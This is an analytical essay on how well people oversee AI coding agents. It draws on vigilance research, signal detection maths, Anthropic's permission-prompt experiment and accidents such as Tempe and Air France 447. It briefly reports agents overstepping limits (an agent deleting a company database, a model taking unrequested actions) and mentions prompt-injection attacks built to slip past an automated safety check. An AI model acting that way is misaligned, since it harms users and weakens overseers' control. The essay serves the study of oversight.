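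An agent that asks about missing information may still fail to recognise danger. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database treated the deletion as a solution, and an agent that is confidently wrong has no uncertainty to report. More capable models are not necessarily more restrained either. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6, which it has since replaced, was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, although it rarely did so.

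### Silent failures and *Looks Fine to Me*

A silent failure is an error that raises no alarm and passes the visible checks. In the example, one of the ten dangerous actions raises no alarm, and neither do about 9,790 harmless ones. An overseer who takes silence to mean safety will be right more than 99.9% of the time. People make the same assumption even when it is wrong far more often. In the first of Manzey and colleagues' experiments, participants almost always accepted a green light if it was right at least 86% of the time. When participants could check the green lights, and 7% of the lights were wrong, they checked about 40% of them, but only about 9% once they had a third task to do.

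In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied silent failures in a coding agent's work. They first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom admitted not going through much of an agent's work "unless it is not working". They then gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks each, in two rounds of three. In each round the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent defect and one that failed visibly. Participants had to run automated checks on their work and pass them before handing it in. The functions with silent defects passed these checks, while the ones that failed visibly did not pass and came with a comment that exposed the problem. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functionality, and participants could read the code, run their own examples and question the agent.

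In the first round, participants resolved the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks. After seeing their results, they resolved it in 18 of 35 in the second round, but their average confidence barely changed. Of the missed defects with a confidence rating, 79% were rated 4 or 5 out of 5.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went into making the repair, so the difference does not prove that participants would have found the other defects with five more minutes. The six beginners resolved 17% of their defects, and the seven advanced programmers resolved 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

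Most people who missed a defect had tried to check the work. Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but often with checks that could not have exposed the defect, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code was meant to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing it with a cancelled charge would not reveal this, but testing it with a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 tasks. They recognised the defect in 30 of these and repaired it in 26. Two other defects were resolved without such a test.

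The participants might do better or worse at work than in the experiment. Two-thirds of the agent's functions were faulty, far more than most programmers would tolerate, and one participant became more careful in the second round after suspecting a trap. But another said that the tasks felt unimportant and that a serious one would have got more attention. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75% across tasks, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

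Overall, a visible failure did not make participants more suspicious of what came next. They caught 39% of the silent defects before a visible failure and 40% of those after one. But they resolved 12 of 24 (50%) when the silent defect came in the very next task, and 1 of 11 (9%) when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and practice or the particular tasks may explain some of the difference. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. It would fit with the interviews, in which one user recalled that a made-up citation had "snapped me out of it".

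### An overseer whom nothing has alerted

A company should not rely on the engineer to catch whatever its alarms miss. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had a single short function in front of them and a list of what it should do, and they still left 43 of 71 silent defects unresolved. An engineer reviewing a night's work in the morning has far more to read, and her attention may also decline as the session goes on. The company can't tell good reviews from bad ones by asking her whether she is sure, or by watching her. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded eye movements and heart rate and found no reliable sign that someone was about to miss a defect.

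Random inspections are a poor substitute for a trigger. If the engineer inspects 200 of the roughly 9,790 actions that raised no alarm, she has about a 2% chance of inspecting the dangerous one. Over many weeks, such inspections can help the company estimate how often its alarm misses dangerous actions, but they will rarely prevent a particular accident.

She can do more if the company helps her choose what to check. Participants who obtained revealing evidence usually understood it, so the larger difficulty was knowing what to test. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that software could show what a passed check establishes and which requirements remain untested, though they have not tried this. Telling the engineer that no program has read the volume for 30 days, and that nobody has checked the quarterly jobs, would be more useful than telling her only that the volume is unused.

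The company can also make some silent failures visible. The agent could disconnect the volume but wait a while before deleting the data. If the invoicing program needs the volume, it will then fail while the engineer can still reconnect the volume. For a program that runs once a quarter, the wait would have to last at least three months.

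## Whether the overseer is still paying attention

An alarm that reaches the engineer in time doesn't help if she approves the agent's request without reading it. Her attention can fail in several ways, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

The vigilance decrement is the tendency to miss more rare signals as a watch goes on. If the engineer follows her agent's log for two hours, she will probably notice fewer oddities at the end than at the start. Complacency means watching an automated system too little because it rarely fails. It can be present from the start of a watch, as when an engineer whose agent has behaved well for months opens her email as soon as the agent starts work. Automation bias affects her judgement even when she does look, as when she sees a recent file on the storage volume but still believes the agent's statement that nobody uses the volume. Approval fatigue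 is the habit of approving prompts without examining them after seeing many routine ones.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British aircrews watched radar screens for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay. They were trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the test Mackworth devised. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face in equal steps, one every second. Participants had to report when it skipped a step, which it did 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements.

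*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Academies book on the crews of armoured vehicles, describes a two-hour test in which participants watched for signals. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Participants who rested for 30 minutes after the first half hour recovered completely. Another group did the test while waiting for a telephone call, which made them worse overall, but their performance rose sharply when the call came after an hour and they were told to try harder. A third group had a second display showing an aircraft that would enter a danger zone after an hour, and was told to expect more signals then. This made no difference, so the interruption may have helped the telephone group more than the encouragement did.

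Many later experiments confirmed the decline. At least half of the final loss happens in the first 15 minutes. The size of the decline varies a great deal, and Teichner (1972) found that detection across 37 studies depended mainly on the kind of signal and how well people detected it at first. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces results from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. Detection fell from about 85% to 75% in one laboratory, and from around 70% to slightly over 50% in the other two. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention is therefore best understood as a decline. People an hour into a watch still detect many signals, but too few for a company to rely on them as its only protection.

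A coding agent's log is much busier than Mackworth's clock, but this may not help the engineer. In laboratory tasks, people detect fewer signals when harmless events come faster, and their performance usually declines more steeply. This happens even when signals make up the same share of events. But in some experiments with complicated displays, where a signal could come from any of 6 to 36 sources, performance declined little or not at all over several hours, although participants missed many signals throughout.

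People miss a larger share of signals when signals are rare. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, which Klein and Feltmate describe, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report rows in which one disk was slightly larger. Such rows made up between 2% and 36% of all rows. When they were more common, people found a larger share of them but also reported more that were not there. A later analysis of 30 studies suggested that detection declines over time partly because people start out expecting too many signals and report too many, then become more reluctant to report them as they learn how rare signals are. The students who answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true seem to have made a similar adjustment.

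### Poor discrimination and reluctance to refuse

The engineer may approve a dangerous command because she cannot tell it from a harmless one, or because she wants to be very sure before she refuses anything. Signal detection theory, which researchers began to apply to vigilance in the early 1960s, separates the two. Let H now be the share of dangerous prompts that she refuses, and F the share of harmless prompts that she refuses. Her sensitivity is

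d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and her tendency to let things pass is

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. An engineer who refuses 84% of dangerous prompts and 16% of harmless ones has a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. If she becomes more reluctant to refuse, she might refuse 50% of the dangerous prompts and 2.3% of the harmless ones. Her d′ is still 2, because she can tell the two kinds apart as well as before, but her c has risen to 1. Someone who refuses both kinds equally often has a d′ of 0.

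Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether people on watch become less sensitive to signals or more reluctant to report them. Two studies from that year reached opposite conclusions. Experiments in the 1970s mostly pointed to growing reluctance, and found a loss of sensitivity only in tasks where events came fast and people had to compare each one with their memory of the last. But a 1995 analysis found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority of the 138 experimental conditions it covered.

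Some of that apparent loss may come from how researchers measure it. Many participants give almost no false alarms even at the start, so their false-alarm rate has no room to fall. If they become more reluctant to respond, H falls while F stays near zero, and the calculated d′ drops even though they can discriminate as well as before. In 2016 Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a stream of words. For one group, the stream included some harder words, the names of animals without four legs, which produced more false alarms. When the researchers compared only these words with the targets, they no longer found a loss of sensitivity, but participants still grew more reluctant to respond.

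People may also stop looking for a while, and neither d′ nor c describes these lapses well. A 2021 analysis found lower sensitivity, more reluctance and more lapses, but when other researchers applied its method to a much larger set of data, they found lapses instead of a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate think the loss is sometimes real and that researchers need better methods to show when. A company needs a different remedy for each problem. A clearer prompt can help an engineer who confuses dangerous commands with harmless ones, and a reward for refusing may help one who is too reluctant to refuse, but neither does much for an engineer who is not looking.

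### Exhausted or underused

Psychologists also disagree about why attention declines. Some think watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource faster than a person can restore it. Others think so little happens that the person's mind wanders or their responses become automatic. A tired engineer would need a rest or an easier task, while a bored one might do better with more to do.

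There is evidence for both exhaustion and boredom. Performance declines more steeply when events come fast, which looks like exhaustion. So does the result of an experiment in which people watching three displays at once got worse from the first signal. But researchers have reduced the decline by making a task more mentally demanding, which fits the boredom account better. This helped only up to a fairly low level of demand, beyond which performance got worse and the decline returned. In another experiment, people practised for several hundred trials until the task took almost no effort, and their performance then held steady throughout the watch.

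Klein and Feltmate doubt that any single cause explains all the results. A company therefore can't choose a workload for its overseers from theory alone and would have to measure how many dangerous actions they catch.

### One dangerous command in each session

An agent that shows a permission prompt stops and waits for an answer, so the engineer cannot miss the prompt as she might miss a skipped step on a clock. She can, however, answer it without reading it. A closer laboratory parallel is a task in which people see a stream of single digits and press a key for every digit except one, such as 3. People still press the key for the 3, even though they can easily tell it from the other digits. A recent study linked these errors to a bias towards responding, and suggested that the digits are too easy to tell apart for the task to measure vigilance.

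In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on permission prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

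The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The check blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers refused 6 that the check allowed, so both caught the same 137 commands and both missed the same 110.

The testers would have added little as a second line of defence. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught 6 of them, about 5%. A company using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

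Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue. But even early in a session, testers let through about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue from that session's prompts cannot explain most of the misses. Perhaps the testers were already in the habit of approving prompts, or cared little about an environment where they had nothing to lose.

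### How people use prompts at work

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's prompts, compared with 93% in Anthropic's earlier post on how it built the automated check. A high approval rate does not by itself show that people have stopped reading, because if 1% of prompts were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99%.

Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for a whole task. Anthropic takes this as evidence that people examine plans more closely, which seems likely. But users can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, such as wanting a different design, so the two rates do not measure the same thing.

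Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts, which means they don't review some commands at all. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow practically anything, such as any command that starts Python. About 62% of users had at some point turned permission checks off or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

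Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check.

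This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions and don't measure how likely harm is in an ordinary one. Anthropic also doesn't report how many of the harmful actions had triggered an approval prompt. Some may have run under a user's own broad rule, which the automated check ignores.

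### What the experiment leaves open

The comparison favours Anthropic's own product. The company has a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions, and it reports that business customers who use the automated check complete about 25% more code changes. Willison, who had reproduced Yue's screenshots, agreed that constant approval requests do not make people behave safely, but pointed out that the check still let 11% of the commands through.

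Willison wanted more independent confirmation of another claim in the post, about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. A testing company made 720 such attempts against Claude models with the automated check, and none succeeded. The test did not compare the check with human reviewers, and even without the check, fewer than 0.1% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran a separate pilot using synthetic attacks designed to get past the check, and improvements reduced the check's miss rate from 12% to 7%. These results are little evidence of how well people pay attention, because they measure how well software resists attack.

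A larger gap in the main experiment is that Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands. If they refused 13.6% of those too, they showed no ability to recognise danger. For illustration, the missing number can come from ordinary use, where people refuse about 3% of prompts. With H = 0.136 and F = 0.03,

d′ = −1.10 − (−1.88) ≈ 0.8

c = −(−1.10 − 1.88) / 2 ≈ 1.5

On these figures, the testers could barely distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones and were very reluctant to refuse. People with the same d′ but no bias either way would have refused about 65% of the dangerous commands and about 35% of the harmless ones. Telling overseers to be more suspicious would therefore cause many needless refusals unless it also made them read more carefully.

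The 3% comes from other people answering other prompts, and includes refusals that had nothing to do with danger. The estimate of d′ depends heavily on this figure. It would be about 1.2 if the testers refused 1% of harmless commands, and about 0.2 if they refused 10%. The calculation also treats 1,053 people as one average reviewer. Perhaps about one tester in seven read every prompt and the rest read none, in which case no individual tester had a d′ of 0.8.

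The same gap makes the fall from 17% to 5% hard to interpret. If F stayed at 3%, d′ would fall from about 0.9 to 0.2, suggesting that testers had nearly lost the ability to recognise danger. But if testers also refused fewer harmless commands, and F fell from 3% to 0.5%, d′ would stay at about 0.9 and the whole decline would reflect a growing reluctance to refuse commands.

The decline may also reflect differences between testers. Anthropic does not say whether it randomly assigned when the dangerous command appeared. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the fastest to click through, and might have missed the command at the start as well.

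Anthropic's published false-alarm rate for the automated check comes from a separate, earlier test, in which the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, a somewhat worse result than in the experiment. Anthropic collected some of these 52 because an employee had refused them, so people do catch some dangerous actions in real work. In the post reporting this test, Anthropic conceded that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, though the experiment is strong evidence that few people do.

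### The crash in Tempe

A test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of March 18, 2018. The car was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. Accident investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

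- About 6 seconds before impact, the operator looked down towards her phone.
- At 5.6 seconds, the car detected the pedestrian. Its software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path.
- At 1.2 seconds, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second in case of a false alarm, and relied on the operator to act.
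- At about 1 second, the operator looked up.
- At 0.02 seconds, she began to steer.

The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin a response that prevented the crash. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down for nearly a third of it. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

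The stream began at 9:16 p.m., before the car reached a public road, so this was not a gradual loss of vigilance. The investigators found no sign that she was tired. They attributed her distraction to complacency, and cited research in which people became worse at detecting a system's failures as those failures became rarer. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. The record doesn't show exactly why she stopped watching, and the job may have bored her, but she was evidently willing to leave the driving to the car.

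Uber's arrangements made this more likely. About five months earlier, it had stopped putting a second operator in each car. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. In their occasional checks between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. Uber nevertheless relied on the operator's attention as its main protection in an emergency. It had switched off Volvo's original emergency braking system because that system's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In simulations by Volvo, its system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed the car to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

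An engineer with a reliable coding agent is in a similar position to the operator but has even less to keep her watching. She may have other work to do while the agent runs, and her employer may expect her to do it.

### Breaks, rotation and fewer prompts

Breaks are the remedy with the best evidence, at least for the vigilance decrement. Mackworth's participants recovered fully after half an hour, and much shorter breaks may be enough. In a 1958 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the fall in detection and the slowing of responses. But a break can at best restore people's initial performance. If Anthropic's testers had stayed as alert as they were early in a session, they would still have missed about 83% of the dangerous commands. A break also would not have helped an operator who started a television show before her trip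 began.

Rotation applies the same principle to a task that somebody has to watch continuously. After the crash, Uber limited operators to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a compulsory break after two. Both periods are longer than the half hour in which most of the decline in attention occurs in laboratory tests, although driving is more varied than watching a clock. Each new overseer of an agent also has to learn what the agent has been doing, so changing overseers every half hour could reduce understanding more than it improves attention.

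Uber also put a second person back in each car. In the NTSB's view, the second operator could spot hazards the first missed and remind the first to do the job. Two reviewers who each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands would together catch about 25% if their misses were independent. They would catch fewer if they tended to miss the same commands, or if each relied on the other to read the prompt.

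The cars gained a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. Software for agents could similarly flag approvals that come too fast for anyone to have read the command. That would catch reflexive clicking, but it would miss an engineer who looks at a prompt for ten seconds while thinking about something else.

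Showing people fewer prompts addresses approval fatigue more directly. Gusto, a payroll company, adopted Anthropic's automated check because the volume of requests was pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. If software or a rule removes the harmless prompts, a larger share of the rest will be dangerous, and the laboratory results suggest that people will then catch more of the dangerous ones. But fewer prompts alone would probably not be enough, since Anthropic's testers did badly even before they had seen many.

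It also matters which prompts remain. If an automated check sends people the actions it considers dangerous, they at least have a warning. If they review only the actions the check has allowed, they have to spot very rare dangers that the check missed. The testers' 6 catches out of 116 came from commands of that kind. Asking people to approve a whole plan may use their attention better, provided the agent keeps to the plan and asks again when it has to depart from it.

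### Planted test cases

Airport security software inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of real bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted the fake items. A company could do the same with permission prompts by occasionally showing its engineers a dangerous command that will never run. Anthropic's experiment shows that this is technically possible, because the vendor only had to change the text on the screen.

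Planted commands would make dangerous-looking commands less rare. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and the company replaces one in fifty with a planted command. An engineer who answers a hundred prompts a day would see two dangerous-looking commands every day instead of one every ten days. In several experiments, people who trained with frequent signals detected more of them later, even when signals had become rare. Telling people how well they were doing also reduced or removed the vigilance decrement in Mackworth's studies. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* resolved more defects after they saw their first results.

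The method would probably also lead engineers to refuse more harmless commands, since more frequent signals led to more false reports in Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiment. Engineers might learn to recognise the planted commands, especially if these were cruder than real mistakes or did not fit the agent's task. An engineer who came to assume that every alarming prompt was a test might even approve a real mistake. The software should therefore treat an approved test as a mistake and tell the engineer at once what the command would have done.

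Planted commands might not improve attention. Anthropic planted only one per tester, so its experiment cannot show whether people do better after the first. But planted commands would still let a company measure H and F for the same people doing their real work, which approval rates cannot do. At two a day, planting 50 commands would take 25 working days. If an engineer caught half of them, the company would know her catch rate to within about 14 percentage points, but only for the kinds of danger that somebody thought to plant.

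## Losing track of what the system is doing

Suppose the engineer stays alert all evening and reads every line her agent prints as it moves the shop's customer records to the new database. If the agent stops at two in the morning and asks her to finish the job, she may still be unable to, because she may not have worked out what the changes mean for the shop.

Researchers call what she lacks situation awareness. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies how pilots and other operators work with machines, divides it into three levels:

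- **Perception.** The engineer sees that the agent has switched the shop's website to the new database.
- **Comprehension.** She realises that the invoicing program still reads the old database, so new orders are not reaching it.
- **Projection.** She anticipates that the invoices due out at six will omit every order since the switch.

Attention helps mainly with perception. The engineer may read the log carefully and see that the website now uses the new database. But the invoicing program does not appear in the log, because the agent never touched it. She can understand the problem only if she already knows that the program exists and which database it reads, and she can anticipate the faulty invoices only if she also knows when they go out.

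An attentive person can also be wrong about what a system will do with an instruction. Slides from SA Technologies, Endsley's company, list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 on its approach to Strasbourg. The crew may have entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees.

Endsley developed a test of awareness in which researchers freeze a simulation, blank the displays and ask participants what is going on. Researchers dispute whether the answers predict performance. *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025) rejects claims by Bakdash and colleagues that the link is weak, and cites Endsley's own 2021 review of 243 studies. Of the studies that used objective measures, 89% found that awareness predicted performance, with an average correlation of 0.46. That correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the differences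 in performance, so some people will do much better or worse than their awareness would suggest.

### Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment

People who stop taking part in a task can lose track of it even while they watch. Researchers describe them as out of the loop when they no longer know the state of the task well enough to step in. In a well-known 1995 demonstration of this, Endsley and Esin Kiris had students make navigation decisions for a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends choices. The researchers compared five levels of automation, most of which have a close equivalent in work with AI agents.

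| Level | What the person did | Similar arrangement with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Chose and acted alone | The engineer does the migration herself |
| Decision support | Chose and acted after seeing a recommendation | The agent suggests commands and she types them |
| Consensual | Agreed to the system's choice before it acted | The agent shows a permission prompt |
| Monitored | Could veto the system's choice | The agent works while she watches and can interrupt |
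| Full automation | Had no part in the decision | The agent works overnight |

The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually, and those who had worked with intermediate levels fell in between. Awareness followed a similar pattern. Participants still knew the facts on the screen but had a poorer grasp of what they meant.

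Endsley and Kiris considered several explanations, including complacency and the different feedback people get when a machine does the work. They concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. A person who has to choose a route compares the options and works out what each one implies, while a person watching the system choose can skip that effort. Memory research has found a similar pattern, called the generation effect, in which people remember material better if they produced it themselves than if they only read it.

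The experiment supports this explanation because participants had no other task to distract them and their perception did not suffer, as it should have if they had simply stopped looking. But the experiment measured a delay in fairly simple decisions by students, so it cannot show how much worse an experienced engineer would do in a difficult migration.

The table also suggests that a permission prompt involves people less than it seems to. The agent has already compared the options and chosen a command by the time the engineer sees the prompt. Even if she reads every prompt carefully, she may understand the migration less well than if she had chosen the steps herself.

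### The lumberjack effect

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. They considered four stages of a task: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted automation as greater if it did more of the work at any one stage or extended to later stages. An agent that only lists the programs using a database is therefore less automated than one that also decides which program to move first.

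Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers worked with rankings. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. If no results are tied,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose an experiment compares low, medium and high automation, and people recover from a failure best with low automation and worst with high. In all three pairs of levels, people recover worse with the higher level, so τ is −1. If they instead recover best with low automation and worst with medium, they do worse with the higher level in two pairs and better in one, so τ is about −0.33.

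| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation tended to improve routine performance and reduce workload, but people were less aware of what was happening and did worse when they had to take over. The researcher Christopher Wickens named this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder.

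The benefit of automation in routine work is much better established than the harm when it breaks down. Of the nine experiments that measured performance after a breakdown, five found that more automation made it worse, three found practically no relationship and one found an improvement. Awareness fell in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The researchers counted some mistakes, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness, although a person may follow bad advice for other reasons. Because the method uses only rankings, a delay of one second counts for as much as a delay of ten minutes.

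The researchers found a stronger pattern in six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for choosing actions. The average τ for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. They concluded that people are most vulnerable when they no longer choose what to do, and advised designers to keep them involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a manual takeover is a serious concern. This advice fits the result of Endsley and Kiris, but the −0.90 average is uncertain because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Onnasch's research group in Berlin.

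Even a real trade-off can be worth accepting. Suppose a more autonomous agent saves the engineer ten minutes a night, but one night in a thousand it causes a failure that takes her 20 hours longer to repair because she has lost track of its work. The extra repair time averages 1.2 minutes a night, so the company still saves time overall. It would be worse off if such a failure took more than about 167 extra hours to repair, or destroyed something that nobody could repair.

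### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear plants, doubted that the results would hold for professionals doing realistic work. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they reported an experiment in which licensed operators used a simulator of a whole nuclear plant.

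Eight crews of three worked through procedures on a computer system with four degrees of automation, from manual to highly automated. Each scenario began with a roughly half-hour test of the pressure relief system. One of 16 small pilot valves failed and left a larger relief valve stuck open, and the crew was supposed to close off the leak with another valve. The same fault caused trouble again during a disturbance and then during an automatic reactor shutdown.

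The degree of automation made no significant difference to how fast the crews responded, how well they handled the fault or how much workload they reported. Their awareness scores rose with more automation, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, objected that the failure was in a valve rather than in the automation being studied. The experiment varied the degree of automation of the procedure system, which remained available and gave no wrong advice, so it could easily have helped people deal with the broken valve. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance during failures.

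In a commentary in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, Endsley (2024) disagreed with the first objection, arguing that many real failures of automation begin with a fault outside the automation, and that in this experiment the procedure system could not continue once the valve had stuck. But she accepted the other criticisms and added some of her own, including that all four scenarios involved a stuck valve, so the crews would hardly have been surprised after the first.

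The awareness measure is the weakest part of the nuclear study. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight plant measurements were, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. As Wickens and colleagues pointed out, an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the stuck valve was a recurring problem that operators had to keep in mind throughout, and that the questionnaire's developers knew the work well. They also described an earlier eye-movement measure that had agreed moderately well with a test that interrupts operators to question them. That agreement does little to validate the questionnaire, which asked about importance and not about the state of the plant.

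Skraaning and Jamieson had a better answer to Endsley's argument that eight crews were too few to reveal a difference in performance. They had already added data from two more scenarios and still found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They put the statistical power of this larger analysis, its chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed, at 94%. It could have missed a smaller effect, but probably not a large one. They also denied that the task was simple or predictable. Crews had to deal with several problems at once, and some never found the solution even though the same kind of fault kept recurring.

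Some of the study's data support its critics. As the automation did more, operators reported being more out of the loop and rated their cooperation with it lower, according to *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning's slides on four of their studies. Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the ratings might reflect unfamiliarity with the automation or a dislike of it. Both readings are possible, since people can feel lost and still perform well.

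Another study in the slides more closely resembles work with agents. In 2009 an automatic system took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the recordings for moments when operators had lost track of what the system was doing and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected fall in performance had not occurred.

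Endsley also reviewed a published list of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents related to automation, and classified 58% as involving people who were out of the loop or had poor awareness. Professionals outside the laboratory can therefore lose track of what automation is doing, but the list can't show how often this happens, because it leaves out all the flights on which crews used the same automation and coped.

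The nuclear results are therefore reasonable evidence that more automation does not necessarily hurt trained crews when equipment breaks and the automation keeps working. They are much weaker evidence about automation that is itself wrong. If a server breaks and the agent correctly reports that it cannot continue, the engineer is in roughly the crews' position, though she is alone and has no written procedure. If the agent has attached orders to the wrong customers and reports success, her position is closer to the one Wickens and colleagues had in mind. Until someone tests engineers on such failures, a company would be unwise to assume that experience will protect them.

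A company also can't predict from a label such as "highly autonomous" how aware overseers will be of what an agent is doing. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to rank six realistic plant scenarios by their level of automation, using records of what the automatic devices and the operators had done. They could justify almost any ranking by changing the formula. An agent's work is similarly hard to classify, because in one evening it may only suggest some steps, ask permission for others and carry out hundreds more unprompted.

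### Air France 447

An Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The French accident investigation authority, the BEA, recovered the flight recorders almost two years later and reconstructed what the pilots did. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) describes how qualified pilots, awake and at the controls, had to take over from the autopilot without warning.

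The captain had left to rest about eight minutes earlier. Of the two co-pilots, the one flying had 2,936 hours of experience and his colleague had 6,547. At 2:10:05 a.m. the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The less experienced co-pilot took the controls and pulled the nose up sharply. Within about ten seconds his colleague said they had lost the speeds, but neither of them called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

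The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet and slowed. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle to support the aircraft, and the remedy is to lower the nose. A stall warning started 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither co-pilot mentioned it, and the one flying kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

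The left-hand display showed the wrong airspeed for only 29 seconds, and the right-hand one for at most 61. But another alarm, which warns that the plane has left its chosen altitude, sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning, and the BEA thinks the pilots may not have recognised the stall warning amid the noise. They also had to interpret a series of messages about systems that had switched off, none of which stated that the airspeed readings disagreed.

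The co-pilot who was flying seems to have misunderstood the situation. He said he had the impression they "have speed", cut the engine power and tried to extend the air brakes, as a pilot would if the aircraft were going too fast. The shaking from the stall may have misled him, because his training materials associated it with excessive speed as well. The flight computers had also switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling, and if he did not realise this, a stall warning would have made no sense to him.

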